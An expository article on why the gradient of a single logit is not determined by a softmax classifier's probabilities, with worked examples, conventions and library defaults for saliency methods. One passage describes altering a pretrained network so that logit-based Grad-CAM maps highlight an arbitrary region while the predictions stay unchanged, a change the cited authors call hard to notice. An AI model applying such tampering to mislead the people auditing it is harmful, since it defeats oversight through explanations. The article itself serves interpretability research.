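# Why the gradient of a single logit is not determined by a softmax classifier, and what follows for gradient-based explanations

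## Classifiers, logits and gradients used as explanations

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most neural-network classifiers first compute one number per class, called the *logit* of that class, and then convert the logits into probabilities with a fixed formula called the *softmax*. One way to investigate why a network classified a photograph as "cat" is to measure how one of these outputs would respond to a small change in each pixel. This response is a gradient, and a family of explanation methods colours each pixel by the size of the gradient at that pixel. Many of these methods use the gradient of a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, questioned whether that gradient holds any information about how the classifier tells the classes apart.

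### From an input to a loss

A computer stores an input as a list of $D$ numbers, written $x$. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, $D$ is 150,528. The network is a function $f$ that takes these numbers and returns $C$ others, one for each class: the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. A logit may be positive or negative, and the logits need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax turns them into probabilities:

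$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp f_j(x)}$$

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every term positive, and divides each term by their sum, which makes the results add up to one. The class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability.

Training also requires a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, which for class $i$ is $\ell_i(x) = -\log p_i(x)$. This loss is zero when class $i$ has probability one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss of the correct classes.

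A toy classifier with two input features shows the whole pass. Let $x_1$ measure how pointed any ears in the picture are and $x_2$ how much fur there is, and let the three logits be

$$f_{cat} = 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2, \qquad f_{dog} = -0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2, \qquad f_{car} = 0.$$

For a picture with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities.

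| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Loss if this class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| car | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

A real network has millions of weights between the pixels and the logits, but the steps after the logits are the same as in the table.

### What a gradient with respect to the input measures

The gradient of an output with respect to the input is the list of its $D$ partial derivatives, one per feature. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes for a small change in that feature, with all the others held fixed. Backpropagation, which is used in training to compute gradients with respect to the weights, can also compute this gradient by holding the weights fixed and differentiating with respect to the input.

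In the toy classifier the gradient of the cat logit is $(0.5, 1.5)$. Raising the ear score by 0.1 raises the cat logit by 0.05, and raising the fur score by 0.1 raises it by 0.15. Because the toy logits are linear, these rates are the same at every input and coincide with the coefficients in the formula. A deep network is far from linear, but in a small neighbourhood of any one input it behaves approximately as if it were:

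$$f_i(x + \delta) \approx f_i(x) + \nabla_x f_i(x) \cdot \delta$$

This is the first-order Taylor expansion, and the entries of the gradient are its coefficients. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the manual for a library of explanation methods, interprets the absolute values of these coefficients as feature importance. The reasoning is that a feature with a large coefficient in a linear model strongly affects the result, so a pixel with a large gradient entry should do the same near this particular image.

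### The saliency map of 2013

Using gradients to explain deep image classifiers goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers in 2010. Simonyan and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes of the 2013 ImageNet competition. To explain its output for one image and one class, they computed the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the image and took the absolute value of every entry. A colour image has three entries per pixel, so they kept the largest of the three. The result is a map with the same height and width as the image, brighter where the logit is more sensitive to changes in the pixel. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network.

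Simonyan and colleagues gave two reasons for reading bright pixels as important ones. One is the analogy with a linear model. The other is that a large derivative marks the pixels that need to change least to move the score most, and they expected these pixels to lie on the object. They tested this by using the maps to locate objects. They took very bright pixels as samples of the object and dim ones as samples of the background, used a colour-segmentation algorithm to label the rest, and drew a box around the largest connected region as the predicted location. With no bounding boxes in its training data, the procedure reached a top-5 error of 46.4% in the competition's localisation task, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on that task.

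The maps do roughly find objects, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since a network may base its decision on something else. Wang and Wang warn in *Why Not Other Classes?* that people tend to rate a heat map as good when it matches what they see in the picture, even when the model relied on an unexpected feature, such as a person standing in the corner.

Simonyan and colleagues gave their reason for using the logit rather than the probability when describing another procedure in the same paper, which generates a picture of a class from scratch by searching for the image with the highest score. They argued that a search maximising the probability of "cat" could succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes, whereas maximising the logit keeps the search on the class in question. They also tried maximising the probability and found the resulting pictures "not visually prominent".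 They used the same score for the saliency map without a separate argument, although computing the map involves no search that could go wrong in this way.

Gradient-based explanations assume that a pixel matters for the decision if the output is sensitive to it. This assumption went mostly unstated until Shah, Jain and Netrapalli stated and tested it in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then made two new versions of each data set, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked pixels, and trained fresh networks on both. If large gradients mark relevant pixels, the networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate. This was true for small fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers. Across all four data sets, however,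 ordinarily trained networks could grossly violate the assumption, while networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their inputs satisfied it reasonably well.

In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues used images whose relevant part they knew in advance. Each image had a handwritten digit, which determined the class, and a square pattern with no information about the class, placed one above the other in random order. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. They propose that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They report that their results also hold for gradients of the loss, so using the logit cannot be the cause of this failure.

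### Logit, probability or loss

Someone who wants a gradient can stop at any of three points on the way from input to loss. The *logit-gradient* of class $i$ is $\nabla_x f_i(x)$ and the *loss-gradient* is $\nabla_x \ell_i(x)$; both terms come from Srinivas and Fleuret. Between the two lies the gradient of the probability, $\nabla_x p_i(x)$. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability, the last two are closely tied:

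$$\nabla_x \ell_i(x) = -\frac{\nabla_x p_i(x)}{p_i(x)}$$

At a given input they differ only by a negative factor, and a map of absolute values ranks the pixels identically whichever of them it uses. The logit-gradient has no such tie to either. By the chain rule the loss-gradient involves the gradients of all the logits, each weighted by its class's probability:

$$\nabla_x \ell_i(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j(x)\, \nabla_x f_j(x) - \nabla_x f_i(x)$$

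In the toy classifier, the logit-gradient for the class "cat" ranks the two features in the opposite order from the gradients of the probability and the loss. The logit-gradient is $(0.5, 1.5)$, the gradient of the probability is $(0.193, 0.090)$ and the loss-gradient is $(-0.290, -0.135)$. Fur matters three times as much as ears by the logit-gradient, but less than half as much by the other two. Changing the scores directly confirms the second ranking for the probability, since raising the ear score by 0.1 increases the probability of "cat" from 0.665 to 0.684, while raising the fur score by 0.1 increases it only to 0.674. Fur raises the dog logit as fast as the cat logit, so more fur helps "cat" only against "car", whose probability was already low.

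Researchers therefore need to state which score they are explaining. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes that they do so each time, because two explanations of the same output can rest on different scores. It is easy to switch between scores inadvertently. Nguyen lists the log-probability of the next token as the score for next-token prediction, but differentiates that token's logit in the experiments.

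Published methods usually use the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret list several that rely on single logits, including an earlier one of their own. Two of the best known are SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser heat map from the gradient with respect to a late layer of the network. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. According to Wang and Wang, it was meant for probabilities, but people widely run it on logits because the classifiers they load in PyTorch, a popular neural network framework, usually come without a final softmax.

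The software documentation supports what they say about PyTorch. PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* takes raw logits and applies the softmax internally, so a network trained with it doesn't need its own softmax. The sample code in PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* loads a pretrained image classifier, runs it, and then applies the softmax to its output. In contrast, the classifiers in Keras' *ResNet models* return probabilities by default, though the user can turn off the final softmax.

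This difference matters because some explanation tools differentiate whatever the network outputs. The function documented in Captum's *Saliency* does this. For a ready-made PyTorch classifier, it returns the gradient of a logit, but the network in its usage example outputs class probabilities, so there it returns the gradient of a probability. A reader can't tell from the resulting picture which gradient it shows. Xplique, another explanation library, also uses the network's last layer by default, though Xplique's *Saliency Maps* recommends the layer before the softmax.

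Other tools specifically use the logit. In a Keras tutorial, *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (2020), fchollet removes the softmax from a pretrained classifier before computing the heat map. The score it then prints for "African elephant" is 9.86, which is too large to be a probability. The package pytorch_grad_cam also normally uses logits. Its *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* gives a reason similar to the one from 2013, that the softmax makes the classes compete, whereas with a logit one looks only for positive evidence of the class. The package also offers a softmax version. The sample code in its *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision* draws the heat map with the logit, then imports the softmax version for the part on evaluating explanations.

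For language models, where each class is a possible next token, Interpreto's *Saliency* again uses the logit by default and offers the probability and its logarithm as options. Inseq, a similar library, lets the user choose the logit, the probability or the cross-entropy loss, according to its README.

### Identifiability

Suppose we measure only the differences in height between three children, and find that Ann is 5 cm taller than Ben and Ben is 10 cm taller than Carl. Heights of 150, 145 and 135 cm fit these measurements, and so do heights of 140, 135 and 125 cm. We could not find out which heights are right by measuring the differences more carefully. Ann's height is therefore *not identifiable* from these measurements, but the difference between Ann's and Carl's heights is, because it is 15 cm in every case that fits.

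A quantity is identifiable from a classifier's class probabilities if it is the same for any two classifiers whose probabilities agree at every possible input. The class probabilities are the relevant observations because they determine every prediction the classifier makes, how confident it is, and its loss on any example. The condition covers all inputs, including ones that no data set contains, so more data would not make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable.

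A quantity that the differences don't determine still has a value. Ann has a height, and anyone with a tape measure can find it, just as anyone with access to a network's weights can compute any gradient. But someone who knows only the differences can't work out Ann's height from them, and her height by itself does not explain why she is taller than Ben.

The same holds for rates of change. If the record covers several years but still contains only differences in height, it shows whether Ann is growing faster than Ben, and by how many centimetres a year, but not how fast Ann is growing.

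## Adding one function to every logit

A classifier's logits are like the children's heights, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Adding the same number $t$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^t$, and this factor cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(f_i + t)}{\sum_{j} \exp(f_j + t)} = \frac{e^t \exp f_i}{e^t \sum_{j} \exp f_j} = p_i$$

This property is called the *shift invariance* of the softmax. In the cat, dog and car classifier, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 102, 101 and 100. Softmax code usually subtracts the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and avoids values such as the exponential of 1,000, which is too large for the number formats that computers normally use.

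### A shift that depends on the input

The largest logit differs from one input to the next, so this code already subtracts a different number for each input. That is harmless because the cancellation happens at one input at a time and requires only that every class gets the same number there. Srinivas and Fleuret, who presented their paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021, let the number be any function $g$ of the input. Their second classifier has the logits

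$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

If $g$ is differentiable, the new logit-gradients are

$$\nabla_x \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla_x f_i(x) + \nabla_x g(x).$$

Every logit-gradient changes by the same vector, while the probabilities and the loss stay the same at every input. The loss-gradients stay the same too, since two functions that agree everywhere have the same slope everywhere. The change cancels in the earlier formula for the loss-gradient, a weighted average of the logit-gradients minus the one for class $i$:

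$$\nabla_x \tilde\ell_i = \sum_{j} p_j \left(\nabla_x f_j + \nabla_x g\right) - \left(\nabla_x f_i + \nabla_x g\right) = \nabla_x \ell_i + \Big(\sum_{j} p_j - 1\Big) \nabla_x g = \nabla_x \ell_i.$$

The probabilities add up to one, so the average contains $\nabla_x g$ exactly once, and the subtraction removes it. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, did the same calculation for the gradient of the probability and found that this gradient doesn't change either. Srinivas and Fleuret's separate argument against loss-gradients, which uses a rapid sine wave, has to change the loss slightly.

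The two classifiers make the same predictions with the same confidence on every input, but an explanation based on a single logit's gradient can look completely different for each. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". They add on their conference poster that the maps can be arbitrary even for models that generalise perfectly.

In most earlier work on unreliable saliency maps, researchers changed the image slightly and watched the map change. In 2019, Heo, Joo and Moon instead changed the network, fine-tuning it with an extra loss term that depended on the maps. Adding $g$ needs no training and preserves every prediction exactly. The underlying problem was already known, and the 2017 paper on DeepLIFT, an attribution method, had proposed a correction for it.

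### The converse

Adding a common function is also the only way to change the logits without changing the probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_i(x) = f_i(x) - S(x), \qquad S(x) = \log \sum_{j} \exp f_j(x),$$

where $S(x)$ is the same for every class. Now take a second classifier with logits $\tilde f_i$ and the same probabilities at every input, and write $\tilde S(x)$ for its version of this term. Both $f_i - S$ and $\tilde f_i - \tilde S$ equal $\log p_i$, and therefore

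$$\tilde f_i(x) - f_i(x) = \tilde S(x) - S(x).$$

The right-hand side does not involve $i$, so the two classifiers' logits differ by the same function, $g = \tilde S - S$, for every class. This function is unique because the two logits of any single class determine it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives essentially the same proof as a step towards a result about the last layer of a network.

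For the picture with cat, dog and car logits of 2, 1 and 0, $S$ is $\log 11.11$, or 2.41. Subtracting it gives the log-probabilities $-0.41$, $-1.41$ and $-2.41$, which are the negatives of the losses in the earlier table. Any logits that give these probabilities are these three numbers with the same constant added to each. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) prove this result for language models, where the inputs are contexts and the classes are possible next tokens. They write the log-probabilities in a table with one row per context, and show that a table of logits gives the same probabilities if and only if it equals this one with an arbitrary constant added to every entry in each row, where the constant can differ between rows.

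In a softmax classifier with 1,000 classes, the probabilities at each input determine the 1,000 logits except for one number added to all of them. This number can vary from input to input, so it can change the gradient of every logit.

The proof applies to each input separately, but a gradient also depends on nearby inputs. If the probabilities of two classifiers agree throughout a neighbourhood of an image, their logit-gradients at that image differ by exactly $\nabla_x g$. If the probabilities agree only on the images of a test set, even the loss-gradients may differ.

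### How far the freedom reaches

Adding $g = h - f_i$ to every logit changes the logit of class $i$ to $f_i + h - f_i = h$, where $h$ can be any function. For any vector $v$, choosing $h(x) = v \cdot x$ makes the gradient of this logit equal to $v$ at every input. The saliency map for "cat" on a given photograph can therefore show any pattern, such as the outline of a car. With $h = 0$, the map is blank for every photograph, although the network classifies cats as accurately as before.

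The logit-gradient at a single input is thus arbitrary, but over the whole input space the vectors must be the gradients of one function. With two features, for example, $h$ cannot have the gradient $(-x_2, x_1)$ at every point $(x_1, x_2)$. These vectors point anticlockwise around the origin, so $h$ would rise by $2\pi$ over one anticlockwise trip around the unit circle, yet it would have to end at its starting value. For a smooth $h$, the first entry of the gradient must change with $x_2$ at the same rate as the second entry changes with $x_1$, and here the two rates are $-1$ and $1$. With more features, the same condition applies to every pair.

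Despite this restriction, a smooth $h$ can have any chosen gradients at any finite set of different images, and so at all the images in a data set. To build such an $h$, we can draw a ball around each image, small enough that no two balls overlap. Near the centre of a ball, $h$ equals $v \cdot x$, where $v$ is the gradient chosen for that image, and towards the edge it fades smoothly to zero. However, $h$ must bend sharply between similar images, and a network of limited size may be unable to compute it.

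A tighter limit applies to the other classes. They all receive the same $g$, so choosing $h$ for class $i$ settles every other logit as well:

$$\tilde f_j(x) = h(x) + f_j(x) - f_i(x)$$

Choosing the gradient for "cat" therefore also determines the gradient for "dog". The shift doesn't change the difference between the two gradients, so the new dog gradient is the new cat gradient plus the original dog gradient minus the original cat gradient.

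### An example with three classes

For example, a classifier with features $x_1$ and $x_2$ might have the logits $2x_1$, $0$ and $-x_1$. None of them contains $x_2$, so $x_2$ does not affect the probabilities. At $x = (1, 1)$ the logits are 2, 0 and $-1$, and the probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The gradient of the first logit is $(2, 0)$, which is correctly zero for $x_2$.

To turn this gradient into $(0, 5)$, choose $h = 5x_2$, which means adding $g = 5x_2 - 2x_1$ to all three logits.

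| Class | Original logit | Its gradient | New logit | Its gradient | Probability at (1, 1), both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2x_1$ | $(2, 0)$ | $5x_2$ | $(0, 5)$ | 0.844 |
| 2 | $0$ | $(0, 0)$ | $5x_2 - 2x_1$ | $(-2, 5)$ | 0.114 |
| 3 | $-x_1$ | $(-1, 0)$ | $5x_2 - 3x_1$ | $(-3, 5)$ | 0.042 |

At $(1, 1)$ the value of $g$ is 3, so the new logits are 5, 3 and 2. Their exponentials are 148.41, 20.09 and 7.39, and dividing each by their sum, 175.89, gives the same probabilities as before: 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The probabilities also match at every other input, because in both versions the first logit exceeds the second by $2x_1$ and the third by $3x_1$.

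The new gradient of the first logit is nonzero only for $x_2$, the irrelevant feature. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 raises all three logits by 0.5, so no probability changes. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 leaves the first logit at 5 and lowers the others to 2.8 and 1.7, so the probability of the first class rises from 0.844 to 0.871. It rises by the same amount in the original version, where the first logit rises to 2.2 and the third falls to $-1.1$. The loss-gradient for the first class is $(-0.354, 0)$ in both versions.

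Lerma and Lucas describe the general case. If a feature raises every logit at the same rate $K$, the probabilities do not depend on that feature, whatever $K$ is. In the example, $K$ for the feature $x_2$ is 0 before the change and 5 after it. Two irrelevant features with different values of $K$ would appear to differ in importance if judged by their logit gradients.

In the cat, dog and car classifier, it is less obvious which logits are the natural ones than in the example with $5x_2 - 2x_1$, which may seem contrived. The classifier's logits are $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$, $-0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ and $0$, where $x_1$ measures pointed ears and $x_2$ measures fur. Adding $-1.5x_2$ to all three gives $0.5x_1$, $-0.5x_1$ and $-1.5x_2$. Fur is evidence for cats and dogs in the first version and evidence against cars in the second. Both are reasonable descriptions of the same probabilities, but they give the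 cat logit different gradients. The gradient is $(0.5, 1.5)$ in the first version, which makes fur look three times as important as ears, and $(0.5, 0)$ in the second, which makes fur look irrelevant.

### Building the function into a network

An ordinary network can contain $g$ without any extra parts. In most classifiers the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the activations $a(x)$ of the layer before it, plus a constant: $f_i(x) = w_i \cdot a(x) + b_i$. Adding the same vector $c$ to every class's row of weights gives

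$$(w_i + c) \cdot a(x) + b_i = f_i(x) + c \cdot a(x),$$

so the common function is $g(x) = c \cdot a(x)$. The network has as many weights as before, in the same arrangement. If the last layer in the three-class example receives $x_1$ and $x_2$ directly, its rows are $(2, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Adding $c = (-2, 5)$ to each row produces $(0, 5)$, $(-2, 5)$ and $(-3, 5)$, the new gradients in the table.

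Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, consider the simplest case, in which only one entry of $c$ is nonzero. This shifts one feature's weight by the same amount for every class. They also point out that subtracting a large enough number makes positive weights negative, so a feature that seemed to support a class now seems to count against it.

The last layer has a converse too. Two networks with the same probabilities may have different activations before that layer, but Lee and Kondor prove that, under certain conditions, an invertible matrix turns the activations of one network into those of the other. After accounting for this matrix, the weights of the two last layers differ only by a single vector $c$, added to every row. One condition is that the differences between the rows span the whole space of activations, which requires more classes than activations. A language model with a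 large vocabulary can meet this condition, but the image classifier ResNet-50 cannot, because it has 1,000 classes and 2,048 activations before the last layer. The general converse still applies to ResNet-50's logits.

In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) showed the effect of this construction on a real network. They gave the same pretrained network two alternative last layers that differed by a vector common to all classes, so the predictions and the loss were identical for every input. They explained both versions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the value of a logit backwards through the network, layer by layer. The test images were grids of photographs from different classes, and the score was the share of positive relevance that fell on the correct photograph. One version scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

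Engineers also shift last layers for reasons unrelated to explanations. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, wanted to store the last layers of language models with fewer bits per weight. Before rounding the weights, they subtracted a multiple of the average row from every row. They measured how much the shift alone changed the next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. For the models with an ordinary last layer, it was at most about $10^{-9}$.

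Coarse rounding breaks the equivalence. When Phi-4-mini was rounded to four bits per weight with the simplest method, its divergence from the original model was 1.23 without a shift and 0.351 with the shift that Kadav and colleagues selected. Their project depends on this difference, since they look for the shift that gives the least loss from rounding.

Kadav and colleagues also found an exception in Gemma 4, which passes its logits through a tanh function to limit their size before the softmax. Adding $c$ to the weights therefore doesn't add the same number to every logit that reaches the softmax, and they had to restore the missing amount before the tanh. Gemma 4's softmax is still shift-invariant, so adding a common function after the tanh would not change the probabilities.

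With an extra connection, $g$ can also depend on earlier layers. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas altered VGG19, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They summed the activations at the top left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. When they then applied Grad-CAM to the logit, it highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. When they applied it to the probability, it gave the same heat maps as before the alteration.

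Further training on the cross-entropy loss would not repair the altered network. The loss does not depend on the added amount, so its derivative with respect to that amount is zero, and backpropagation passes no gradient through the new connection. Lerma and Lucas infer that training would change the weights of the original and altered networks in the same way, even if it began from scratch with the same initial values. They also warn that anyone with access to a model repository could make such a change, and that it would be hard to notice because the outputs stay the same.

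## What the class probabilities do determine

If two classifiers have the same probabilities, their logits differ by a common function $g$. A quantity computed from the logits at one input is therefore identifiable exactly when adding the same number to every logit leaves it unchanged. A single logit fails this test. The difference between two logits passes it, and has a simple expression in terms of the probabilities:

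$$f_i(x) - f_j(x) = \log \frac{p_i(x)}{p_j(x)}$$

For the picture with cat, dog and car logits of 2, 1 and 0, the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 1. The logarithm of the ratio of the cat and dog probabilities, 0.665 and 0.245, is also 1.00.

### From shift-invariant functions to probabilities

Let $h$ be any function of the $C$ logits. If $h$ depends only on the probabilities, a common shift can't change it. Conversely, suppose that a common shift never changes $h$. The log-probabilities are the logits with the common shift $-S(x)$, so

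$$h(f_1, \dots, f_C) = h(\log p_1, \dots, \log p_C).$$

The right-hand side requires only the probabilities. Ma, Zhou and Yu (2026) prove this result in *Observation-Aligned Mask Priors for Learning Physical Fields from Authentic Occlusions*, and also prove that only one function of the probabilities can reproduce a given $h$. We can therefore compute a shift-invariant quantity without the logits by using the log-probabilities in their place. For instance, the gap between the two largest logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities. The largest logit by itself is not shift-invariant, so this substitution gives the wrong value for the cat picture, $-0.41$ instead of 2.

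Ma and his co-authors needed the theorem for a network that generates maps of the missing pixels in satellite images. They represent each pixel's class, observed or missing, by a pair of logits, add random noise to the logits, and train the network to undo the noise. Adding $a$ to both of a pixel's logits doesn't change the best estimate of its original class, so the network can compute that estimate from the softmax probabilities alone. But it raises the best estimate of the noise by $a/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, so no network that receives only the probabilities can compute the noise estimate.

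The theorem covers strictly positive probabilities, which are the only ones that finite logits produce. As $p_j$ approaches zero, $\log(p_i/p_j)$ grows without limit. On a computer, though, if one logit is 110 below the largest, its probability is too small for the usual 32-bit format and becomes exactly zero, so the difference between the two logits can't be recovered from the probabilities.

Both logits must also belong to the same input for the probabilities to determine their difference. The cat logit may be 9 for one photograph and 6 for another, but the probabilities don't determine the gap of 3, because $g$ can take different values at the two photographs. If the network has a separate softmax at every pixel, as in the work on satellite images, each pixel has its own free shift, so the probabilities determine only the differences between logits at the same pixel.

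### Counting what is determined

The logit differences from any one class $r$ determine all the others, since $f_i - f_j = (f_i - f_r) - (f_j - f_r)$. The class probabilities therefore determine $C - 1$ independent differences among the $C$ logits at an input. With two classes there is only one difference, and many two-class networks output just that number, $z$, and convert it into a probability with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. In such a network $z = \log(p/(1-p))$, so the single logit and its gradient are both identifiable.

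With more classes, we can arrange the logit-gradients at one input in a table with a row for each class and a column for each feature. Writing $J$ for this table and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of $C$ ones, the tables compatible with the probabilities are

$$\tilde J = J + \mathbf{1}\, v^\top, \qquad v = \nabla_x g(x),$$

which means that the same row $v$ is added to every row. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and 150,528 input numbers, the table has about 150.5 million entries, and the probabilities determine all but 150,528 degrees of freedom. The free part is a thousandth of the whole, yet because it enters every row, it leaves no single row determined.

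Now take a weighted sum of the rows, with weights $a_1, \dots, a_C$ that are fixed numbers or depend only on the probabilities. Adding $g$ to every logit changes the sum by $\left(\sum_i a_i\right) \nabla_x g$, so the sum is identifiable exactly when the weights add up to zero. When such weights are fixed, the sum is the gradient of a *contrast*. In the toy classifier, "cat minus dog" has the gradient $(1, 0)$, so only the ears separate cats from dogs. The average of the cat and dog logits minus the car logit has the gradient $(0, 1.5)$, so only fur separates pets from cars. Both statements hold for every classifier with these probabilities.

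In *ECSEL*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) explain a classifier with some quantities that the class probabilities determine and some that they do not. Their model computes each logit as a sum of products of powers of the features, then applies the softmax. One of their measures is the elasticity of a single logit, the percentage change in the logit when a feature rises by one per cent. Suppose that two classes have the logits $x_1$ and $x_2$. Adding $x_2$ to both gives $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_2$, which are formulas of the same type. This changes no probability, but at $(1, 1)$ the elasticity of the first logit with respect to $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.5. Their measure of how a feature moves the boundary between two classes stays the same, because it differentiates the difference between the logits, which is $x_1 - x_2$ in both versions.

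### Three conventions

Someone who still wants one gradient per class can adopt a *convention*, a rule that picks one set of logits out of all the equivalent ones. Three conventions are common. Each subtracts the same function from every logit, and in each the resulting gradient for class $i$ has the form

$$\nabla_x f_i - \sum_{j=1}^{C} w_j\, \nabla_x f_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{C} w_j = 1.$$

The weights on the logit gradients sum to $1 - 1 = 0$, so the result is always a comparison between class $i$ and some mixture of classes. The conventions differ in which mixture they use.

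One option is to choose a reference class $r$ and set its logit to zero:

$$f_i^{\text{ref}} = f_i - f_r = \log \frac{p_i}{p_r}.$$

Here the mixture is class $r$ alone. The reference class itself has a gradient of zero at every input, whatever the network does.

Another option is to make the logits sum to zero by subtracting their mean, which gives the *centred logits*:

$$f_i^{\text{cen}} = f_i - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} f_j = \log p_i - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \log p_j.$$

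The mixture now contains every class with weight $1/C$, including class $i$. In matrix form, centring multiplies the logits, or the table of their gradients, by the projection

$$P = I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

Since $P\mathbf{1} = 0$, we have $P(J + \mathbf{1}v^\top) = PJ$, so the unknown row $v^\top$ disappears. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) applies this projection to language models to find changes to a hidden state that have no first-order effect on the prediction. Such a change can raise the logits, as long as it raises all of them equally.

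The remaining option is to use the log-probabilities as logits:

$$f_i^{\text{log}} = f_i - S = \log p_i, \qquad \nabla_x f_i^{\text{log}} = \nabla_x f_i - \sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j\, \nabla_x f_j.$$

This gradient is minus the loss-gradient. Each class enters the mixture in proportion to its probability, so the comparison changes from one input to the next. We can also write it as a sum of pairwise comparisons,

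$$\nabla_x \log p_i = \sum_{j \neq i} p_j \left(\nabla_x f_i - \nabla_x f_j\right),$$

which shows that it shrinks when the classifier is nearly certain of class $i$, since the other probabilities are then all small. Dividing by $1 - p_i$ removes this effect and gives the gradient of the class's log-odds.

The choice of convention can also depend on what a model's provider reveals. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) records only the 50 most probable next tokens at each step of a language model's output and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Rescaling adds the same number to all 50 log-probabilities, so it doesn't change the differences between them. The centred logits can't be recovered from these 50 values, because computing them requires the mean logit over the whole vocabulary.

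### One feature, several answers

The three-class example has logits $2x_1$, $0$ and $-x_1$. At $(1, 1)$ the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the conventions give the following derivatives with respect to $x_1$.

| Convention | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits as first written | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Reference class 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference class 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
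| Logits sum to zero | 1.67 | −0.33 | −1.33 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.35 | −1.65 | −2.65 |

The centred values are 2, 0 and $-1$ minus their average, 0.33. The values for the log-probabilities are the same three numbers minus their probability-weighted average, which is $0.844 \times 2 + 0.114 \times 0 - 0.042 \times 1$, or 1.65.

For class 1, the derivative is 3 in comparison with class 3, but only 0.35 for the log-probability, because class 1 already has most of the probability and so makes up most of the mixture. For class 2, the two derivatives have opposite signs. When $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.1, class 2 goes from 2.72 to 3.00 times as probable as class 3, but its own probability falls from 0.114 to 0.097 because class 1 gains more. Whether $x_1$ is evidence for class 2 therefore depends on what class 2 is compared with.

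The derivative of the log-probability can also have different signs at different inputs, even though the original logits are linear. At $x_1 = -1$, class 3 has a probability of 0.705 and class 1 only 0.035. The log-probability derivative for class 2 is now $+0.64$, because the mixture consists mainly of class 3. The centred derivative is still $-0.33$.

Centring has its own weakness, because it counts very improbable classes as much as probable ones. Suppose we add a fourth class with the logit $-5x_1$. At $(1, 1)$ its probability is below 0.001. The log-probability derivative for class 2 changes only from $-1.646$ to $-1.640$, and the comparison between class 2 and class 3 does not change at all. But the average of the four derivatives is $-1$, so the centred derivative for class 2 changes from $-0.33$ to $+1$.

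Two people who use the same convention on classifiers with the same probabilities will get the same map. For example, adding $5x_2 - 2x_1$ to every logit of this classifier doesn't change the values under any of the conventions, and all of them assign zero to the irrelevant feature $x_2$. However, the probabilities are no basis for preferring one convention to another, so adopting one doesn't recover a true gradient for class 2. The convention determines which comparison the map shows, so a reader needs to know which convention was used.

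### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians have long dealt with this redundancy in multinomial logistic regression, which is a softmax classifier with linear logits $f_i(x) = \beta_i \cdot x$. Adding the same vector to every $\beta_i$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* gives two ways to write the model, one with a coefficient vector for each of the $K$ classes and one with the $K - 1$ differences $\beta_k - \beta_K$, which make the last class the reference category.

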